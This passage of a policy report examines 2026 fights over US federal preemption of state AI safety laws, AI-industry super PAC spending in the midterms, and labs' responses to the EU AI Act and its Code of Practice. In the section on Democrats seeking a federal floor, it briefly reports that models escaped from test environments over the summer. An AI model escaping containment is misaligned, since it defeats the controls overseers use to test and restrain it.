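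The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew it by again finding that the danger existed. Fines for disobeying could reach $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

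None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power to halt a model. The federal fines would also be much higher than California's. If a lab left one violation uncorrected for 30 days, the maximum would be $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The bill's clause on state laws was less clear. According to the summary, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations," which might mean existing laws would survive. But the same summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The summary gave no expiry date for the preemption, which would have ended after three years in the June draft. The new federal office would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the bill had overridden the state laws immediately, labs might have faced weak rules or none during that period.

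The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. Its comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favorable reactions compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," but thought it would still be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode also saw a clear improvement. Trahan's office chose quotations that helped the bill, and none came from a frontier lab, but several came from people who had criticized the June draft or still wanted changes.

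Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still opposed the override. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This gap mattered because outside auditors depend heavily on what a company shows them.

The sponsors had a practical reason for accepting preemption. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said the country needed a bill that could pass the current Congress and get the president's signature. Republicans controlled both chambers and the president wanted to override state laws, so a Democrat who insisted on a federal minimum that states could exceed would probably have ended up with no bill. Even so, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23, was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

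### Democrats ask for a floor

In September, after models escaped from test environments over the summer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for safety standards set by the government, not the companies. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the bill's text to follow, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The updated bill would set a federal floor instead of a ceiling, have the government assign evaluators to the labs, and allow the government to order a lab to correct problems.

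Trahan had reversed her position on state laws. In July she had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Her fellow Democrat Scott Peters had contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork." The most obvious reason for the reversal is the election, after which Democrats no longer had to offer preemption to get a hearing. The summer's incidents and the campaign against preemption may also have contributed.

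Having the government assign evaluators also answers the objection that, under the July bill, a verification organization chosen and paid by a lab would have had a financial reason to please it. The bill dealt with this through licensing and annual reports by Congress's auditors on whether the organizations were independent. These measures might have revealed a problem without preventing it.

On the day of Trahan's announcement, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a second bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, backed by fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, liked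 that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed by early January expire with the current Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce both. Democrats would then need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and many more to override a veto from Trump, who will still be president. A Democratic majority can block a federal ceiling much more easily than it can enact a floor. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) also expects differences between state laws to continue, but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

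### Do differing state laws cost much?

The most common argument for preemption is that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, makes a careful version of this argument in a draft statute. He writes that a "patchwork" of state and local rules burdens interstate commerce and fragments safety practices, and that it harms startups and open-source developers most. Ball objects mainly to laws on how developers design, train, test and release models. His draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI.

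The frontier safety laws are a poor example of this problem. California's main requirement is a public plan for managing catastrophic risks, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. A lab can use much the same plan in New York and Illinois, and reporting every incident within 72 hours also meets California's usual deadline. The lab must still deal with separate state offices, report imminent dangers faster in California and watch for amendments, but that is little work for a large lab, and startups are largely exempt.

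Illinois's audit will cost more, but that expense comes from the strictness of one state's law, and a uniform national law with audits would impose it too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required annual audits of more companies than California's revenue test covers, and continuous assessment of the largest. Labs could easily have spent more complying with it than with all three state laws together.

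The cost argument is stronger for other AI laws. The June draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as part of a second California law on marking AI-generated content. If states demanded incompatible marks, companies might have to build different versions of a product. Laws on hiring or lending can also apply to thousands of businesses that use AI. A company could reasonably want national rules on these subjects but have little need for them on catastrophic risk. The 2025 moratorium covered catastrophic risk along with these other subjects.

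State laws may also diverge later. If New York had kept its ban on releasing dangerous models, a lab might have had to hold back a model that California allowed, or offer it everywhere except New York. Either would have been a significant burden, but restricting such releases was the purpose of the ban.

### Interstate commerce and China

Labs sell the same models nationwide, so a strict rule in one large state can determine what people in other states get. Supporters of preemption argue that Congress should make such decisions because it represents the whole country. Congress could clearly pass a law like the FRONTIER Act, since the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce.

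Congress's inaction does not make state laws invalid. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law that treated local and outside companies alike would probably survive a similar challenge. The Justice Department could still win against a law that favored local companies or placed very heavy burdens on trade. The ruling helps explain why companies want a federal statute rather than relying on lawsuits alone.

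Congress's power over commerce also allows it to set either a minimum or a maximum standard. With a minimum, Illinois could still require an audit. Someone who wants a maximum has to show that stricter state rules would do more harm than good, which again depends on their costs.

The argument about China depends on how much a law delays American labs. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes some staff time but does not stop research. A rule that held up releases for months might matter if Chinese labs were close behind. By that standard, the July bill posed a larger risk to American competitiveness than the state laws it would have displaced, because it would have let the government suspend a model. Its sponsors still said it would keep the country ahead, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that staying ahead of adversaries required both innovation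 and guardrails.

State laws also apply to Chinese companies that do business in the state and meet the thresholds, although a fine against a developer in Beijing would be hard to enforce. OpenAI's concern was therefore reasonable in principle, but it applies equally to federal rules, so it is a stronger argument for weak regulation than for uniform regulation.

### Why the attempts failed

Supporters attached the moratorium to bills that Congress had to pass. This avoided a separate debate, but it also gave opponents an advantage, because members who wanted the tax cuts or the military budget did not want to risk them over state AI laws. Republican leaders could lose very few votes on the tax bill, and under reconciliation rules, they had to tie the moratorium to broadband money that many of their own states wanted.

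The first two attempts also offered opponents nothing. Tobacco companies had often accepted a modest statewide smoking law in return for preemption, but supporters of the moratorium asked legislators to remove protections and wait. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI later told Roll Call that any national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which the moratorium did not do.

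Opposition crossed party lines for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium in 2025. Some wanted to protect children or musicians, while others disliked the federal government overriding states on any subject. A similar range of groups signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the liberal group Public Citizen. An offer that satisfied some of these opponents could leave the others opposed.

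The later proposals help separate these explanations. Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bill of their own with substantial safety rules, and some critics of their first draft became more favorable. But ARI and conservatives like Roy still opposed preemption. Offering a federal standard seems to reduce opposition without ending it. The comparison is imperfect because the FRONTIER Act came only months before an election, when Congress had little time for a difficult new bill.

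Labs have less to gain from the current proposals. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, which went much further than the voluntary cooperation it had offered in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, that would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a lab could proceed if the testing missed its deadline. Trahan's new version would regulate labs more strictly than the blueprint and would not free them from state laws. If OpenAI or Google supports it anyway, that would be good evidence that the company wants national safety rules, and not only for the preemption that might come with them.

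## The 2026 elections: AI money for and against regulation

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, people on both sides raised money to shape the next Congress. Much of it went to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By Election Day, super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Crypto super PACs had spent $170.5 million on 100 seats. Many published totals combine the two industries into a figure of about $250 million, most of which is crypto spending.

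### How one race can influence many legislators

The AI industry's largest super PAC network spent about $8 million against one New York candidate. Doing the same in all 435 House districts would cost about $3.5 billion, more than a super PAC can afford. But other legislators notice when a colleague comes under attack. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' election spending, argued that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

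The threat of a super PAC attack discourages legislators from sponsoring a strict AI bill more than from voting for it, and a bill that nobody will sponsor never comes to a vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack cuts a legislator's chance of reelection by 15 percentage points. If 50 members vote for the bill and the super PAC will attack one of them at random, a yes vote lowers each member's chance by 0.3 points on average. If instead the bill's author has a 60% chance of being the target, writing the bill lowers the author's chance by 9 points on average. If a rival group promises to defend the author and reduces the damage from an attack to 5 points, that average loss falls to 3 points.

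The crypto industry used this method in 2024 through a network called Fairshake, which, with its affiliates, spent about $135 million. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* quotes a description of its approach to candidates: "if you are anti we will tear you apart." Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, reports that Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Fairshake also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats, so members of both parties could gain its support as well as face its opposition.

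Fortune (2024) noted that Fairshake and its affiliates avoided mentioning crypto in their advertisements. They only needed people to vote against crypto's critics, even if for unrelated reasons. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately. Brown, a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won easily, might have lost anyway, but the claim was useful to Fairshake as long as other senators thought it might be true.

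### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with Fairshake as its model. One of its founders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's spokesman. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national AI standard that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, launched a few months later and supports stronger safeguards. Public First's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws without adequate federal protections in place.

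Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, her database of campaign filings, gave these totals for three of the four in October:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big, $18.1 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $15.5 million |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission, $13.8 million | Defending Our Values |

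Leading the Future had far more money. NOTUS reported that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Those are the network's own totals. The super PAC alone had raised a little over $75 million by June.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million of their own money, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The article also lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS lists the firm itself as a donor, along with the AI search company Perplexity. Neither source lists OpenAI as a donor, though news reports often describe the contest as OpenAI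 against Anthropic. By late June OpenAI was distancing itself from Leading the Future.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation of company money to Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, which could spend it on elections. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff were funding opponents of a group that OpenAI's president supported.

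These distinctions matter for judging what a lab wants, since an executive's gift can reflect personal views the company does not share, but they matter less for judging the effect on elections. Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Even if none of this money came from Anthropic, a large gift restricted to a nonprofit's other work can free the rest of its money for campaigns. Such nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot easily trace the $10 million.

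Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the same quarter. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which one watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total given by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. The center campaigns for limits on election spending. Its figure may be consistent with the $79 million in direct spending because it counts gifts to nonprofits and money that committees had not yet spent.

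Like Fairshake, Leading the Future seldom ran advertisements about its own cause. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, a "MAGA warrior" who could win a fight. The advertisement supported investment in technology to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries promised to oppose Trump and support liberal policies. Legislators who owe their primary victories to such advertisements know which groups paid for them, even though voters gave them no mandate on AI.

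### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025, the Leading the Future network promised to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, the assemblymember who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for Manhattan's 12th congressional district. The network spent about $8.1 million against him.

By Sledge's count, Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, or 42% of their spending on the 2026 primaries. That implies Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. Other pro-regulation groups brought the total supporting him to more than $18 million, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The AI groups supporting him therefore spent more than twice as much as those opposing him.

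On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, who won 39% of the vote in a five-person race. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

By the usual measure of super PACs, Leading the Future had won. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed the other side's explanations, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Future sponsors of AI safety bills could reasonably notice that this bill's author had failed to win a seat in Congress.

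Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores also said the spending had drawn attention to AI. But candidates often gain support as voters get to know them, and the attack brought in the money that paid for his advertisements. His rise could have come from anger at the AI industry or from $18 million of favorable publicity.

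AI money may also have had little to do with the result. Rogelberg reports that people expected Lasher to win and that he received $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Several sides spent large sums, and there is no comparable race without such spending, so nobody can say how Bores would have done if the AI groups had stayed out.

The race is more informative as a test of Leading the Future's threat to campaign against its critics. The group removed one critic, Bores, but the winner was another who had supported the same law. The race also showed that the group's next target might receive millions of dollars in help. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said it was not crazy to argue that the group should have supported Bores. The threat is much weaker if the group seems reluctant to carry it out again, and a person familiar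 with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to repeat so large a negative campaign.

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it had shown how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. This gave other legislators a reason to feel safer, though perhaps only for a while. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs together had about $2.1 million left, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. If Leading the Future had attacked another candidate on the same scale that summer, Public First would have had to raise much more to match it.

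### AI and data centers as voting issues

Piper argued that Fairshake's method would fail for AI because voters pay little attention to crypto but increasingly care about AI. The 2026 polls support only part of this argument. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg reported in June, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

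Data centers mattered more to voters than AI in general. In November voters restricted data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by an average margin of 49 points, according to Fortune. These votes were about land, water and electricity, and someone who opposes a data center nearby may have no opinion on whether frontier labs need outside audits.

In South Carolina's Senate race, AI money gave opponents of the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, something to attack. Graham, who filled her late brother Lindsey's seat in July, said in a debate that "we need to build data centers." American Mission and a pro-data center super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the phrase. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh,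 2026) describes an advertisement from a group supporting Democrats that said data centers were "bankrolling her campaign."

Graham lost by 51.1% to 46.7%, but this does not show that the AI money or data centers caused her defeat. Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats that night (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). One was in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000 and no Democrat had won a Senate seat since 1932. Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

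The AI groups had become more cautious by then. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections as of late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The group finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

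### Why a high win rate says little

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races it spent money on, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

A group with no influence could do almost as well as Fairshake. If it gave money to the same 74 favorites and chose at random in the other 18 races, it would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90%. Fairshake's safe choices show other legislators whom the industry likes, but they are almost no evidence of whether it can change a result. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side, including most of the $64 million that crypto groups spent against Sherrod Brown, who won his race to return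 to the Senate.

AI groups, companies and executives also spent money on candidates who were already likely to win. Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary where he led by 15 to 20 points. AI companies and their executives gave directly to party leaders in safe House seats, including $108,887 to Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,300 to Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. These donors probably wanted goodwill or access, since neither man needed help to win.

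White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI or crypto groups backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio. The following count excludes crypto groups and combines the competitive general elections that White or Sataua reported. It treats each network's spending in a race as one bet, includes primary spending if the candidate reached the general election, and omits a few races still undecided on November 4.

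| Group | Bets won | Bets lost | Millions spent on winning side | Millions spent on losing side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading the Future, with Building the Future | 1 | 3 | $0.26 | $5.90 |
| Public First | 2 | 2 | $0.86 | $1.82 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | 0 | 4 | $0.00 | $2.06 |
| Guardrails Alliance | 1 | 0 | $0.61 | $0.00 |
| You Can Push Back | 1 | 0 | $0.98 | $0.00 |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **$2.71** | **$9.78** |

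The AI groups won 36% of their bets, and 22% of their money went to winners. South Carolina accounts for almost half of the money spent on losers. The separation between AI and crypto money is imperfect. You Can Push Back, for example, focuses mainly on AI regulation but gets its money from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire.

Party explains the results better than AI policy does. All four bets that helped Democrats won, while nine of the ten that helped Republicans lost. Public First supported Republicans Scott Singer in Florida and Rhett Marques in Alabama, and both lost. Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer. Public First nevertheless called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," a description that fits the Democratic victory better than the network's own record.

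Leading the Future said less in November, but in the spring it had claimed victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. It told Fox News that this success had allowed it to support more candidates who wanted a national framework. Those claims may be better founded than the general election record suggests. The 14 bets cover about $12.5 million, or 16% of AI super PAC spending, and most of the rest went to primaries. Advertisements may matter more in primaries because voters cannot simply choose by party. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners, a much better record than in November. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

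### What the next Congress can show

An election result can show whether a super PAC's candidate won, but not whether making an example of an opponent changed what other politicians did. The clearest evidence so far comes from politicians who were not deterred. Lasher continued to support regulation. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia criticized AI super PAC money, won his state Senate race, and said he would keep working on AI policy. Neither case shows how many legislators quietly decided not to write a bill.

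Votes on the AI bills awaiting the new Congress could provide better evidence of influence. Members who received money from Leading the Future will probably be more likely to vote to override state laws, but this would not show influence by itself, because the group chose people who already agreed with it. Stronger evidence would be a member changing position after receiving the group's support or seeing it attack a colleague, while similar members in safer seats did not. The same test applies to Public First and votes for stricter rules.

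Roll-call votes will miss some of the effect. A lopsided vote can hide support for the losing side, as with the 2025 moratorium, and members can weaken a bill in committee without a recorded vote. Sponsor lists may reveal more, since the threat falls mostly on members who lead. If few members from competitive districts sponsor strict AI bills early in 2027, even though voters are worried about AI and Democrats control both chambers, that would suggest the money had some effect.

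## The European Union: how labs responded to an enacted law

Much of the AI money in the 2026 US elections went toward shaping a federal law that Congress had not yet passed. The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has imposed binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The labs could no longer prevent the law, but they could still choose how fully to comply, influence how officials applied it, ask for changes or leave the EU market.

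### Duties, thresholds and dates

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many kinds of tasks. Their developers must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces these rules.

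Developers have further duties if a model may pose "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm from causes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act adds no revenue test, so it reaches some smaller developers. More than 30 models had passed the threshold by May 2026, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions.

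The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A lab with revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, whereas California can fine it at most $1 million per violation.

The duties and the power to enforce them began on different dates:

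| Date | What began or will begin |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on newly released general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine their developers |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on models released before August 2025 |

For the first year, then, labs had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce.

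### Lobbying over the legislation

The labs lobbied hardest against strict rules while the Act was still a draft. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, has collected their positions. In 2022 and 2023, Google DeepMind asked EU institutions not to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk," a category that covers uses such as hiring and carries strict duties. OpenAI argued that a model like GPT-4 should face strict duties only once someone adapted it for a particular use. Meta wanted exemptions for open-source models. The institute found no public information about Anthropic or xAI lobbying on the Act.

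These companies had a reasonable point. The same model can write birthday cards or screen job applicants, and screening applicants is much more likely to harm someone. But a business that builds a hiring tool on GPT-4 cannot retrain the model or see everything OpenAI learned from testing it. If all the duties fell on that business, OpenAI could fix the model but would not have to.

OpenAI also came close to threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

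European developers had a better route into the negotiations through their own governments. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied against binding rules on foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed governing these models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The Act needed the support of most member states, so opposition from three of the largest put the whole Act at risk.

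Negotiators reached a compromise that December. General-purpose models stayed out of the high-risk category, as Google and OpenAI had wanted, but the Act imposed separate binding duties on their developers, backed by fines. It stated those duties in broad terms and left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Self-regulation did not replace the binding rules, but developers could use the code to show that they complied with them.

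### Drafting the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but the Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the lead drafters because developers would be the ones following the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies a privileged position.

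The drafters had good reason to talk to developers separately, because they needed to know which tests a lab could run. But the separate talks gave developers more chances to argue against a requirement than its supporters got to defend it.

The most disputed change came in March 2025, when the third draft made it optional for developers to assess several risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The change suited developers, but it also had a legal basis in the Act, which defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, whereas much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. The final Code, published in July 2025, tells developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks. It requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological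 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, who commit to writing and following a risk management framework if they sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission offered signatories the prospect of less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

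### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. No Chinese company was on the first list, according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. If regulators treat the Code as the normal standard, Meta may end up doing much of what it requires without the benefits of signing. That would strengthen Kaplan's objection, because a voluntary document would in practice have extended the law.

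xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach." It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This partial signature suggests that the safety requirements were not what xAI found most costly. Copyright may have mattered more, since xAI, like other labs, trains its models on huge amounts of other people's writing.

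Other companies signed the Code while lobbying to change the rules. When Google signed, it said the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Mistral signed in July 2025, the same month it joined an open letter asking the EU to postpone major parts of the Act for two years, including the duties on its own models.

Labs have also kept products out of the EU, though the best-known example had little to do with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators was over using people's posts to train AI, and those duties would not apply for more than a year. A company that withholds a product may be avoiding a legal risk, pressing for a change in the rules, or both.

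The labs were thus more confrontational before the Act passed than afterward. That fits the prediction that firms comply when penalties are likely and resistance is unlikely to succeed. But signing the Code was a weak test of this prediction, because no fine was possible for another year and the Code resembled safety frameworks that several labs had already published. Compliance was also poor with a duty the labs disliked more, which was to publish summaries of their training data. In August 2026 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only cursory summaries and some had published none.

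### The campaign for delay

More than 40 large companies, including Mistral, signed the "Stop the Clock" open letter. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

The final Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules had been due to apply six days later. The Omnibus delayed them until December 2, 2027 (16 months), for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

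It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the original proposal had also left the AI Office's powers over these models unchanged. The companies behind "Stop the Clock" had asked for both delays but got only the one that mattered less to frontier labs and more to employers, banks and manufacturers.

The labs gained some smaller benefits from the Omnibus. Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. A lab that makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, will mostly answer to the AI Office instead of regulators in each country. That saves it work, but it also gives the AI Office more control, including powers to inspect premises and impose repeated penalties.

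The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. This may help Meta, because approval might have put pressure on companies that had not signed. The stated reason for the removal was that codes have only "limited legal effect," so formal approval was unnecessary. The change does not show that Meta asked for it.

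The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect: from December 2, 2026, it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission had opened an investigation into X in January over such images made with its Grok tool. That investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, so it is not enforcement of the AI Act.

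### The defects that simplification fixed

The best argument for the delay is that companies could not have complied properly in August 2026. Under the Act, they were meant to rely on technical standards, which describe, for example, how to test a hiring tool for accuracy. The standards were late, as were the national authorities and the system for certifying products. Member countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their contact point for enforcement. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

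A small manufacturer in that position would have had to guess what regulators wanted, pay lawyers and consultants, and perhaps redesign its product when the standards came out. Some of the original rules were also badly drafted. The definition of a "safety component" could have put a machine's convenience features in the high-risk category. Machinery makers faced overlapping requirements from two laws, so the Omnibus moved most of their AI duties into the machinery law. It also let more small companies use a simpler quality management system.

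These problems would have justified changes even if no company had lobbied for them, but they do not show that the EU chose the best solution. The Commission had proposed tying the delay to when the standards were ready, whereas the final law set fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards arrive early, job applicants will still have to wait until December 2027 for protection. The delay also rewards governments and standards bodies for missing their deadlines.

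The argument is much weaker when applied to the labs' own duties. The Code was ready before those duties began, though only by about three weeks, and the labs had another year before they could be fined. They also had far more lawyers and engineers than a small manufacturer. The Omnibus made roughly this distinction, which is a reason not to treat all of it as a concession to large AI companies.

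### From questions to possible investigations

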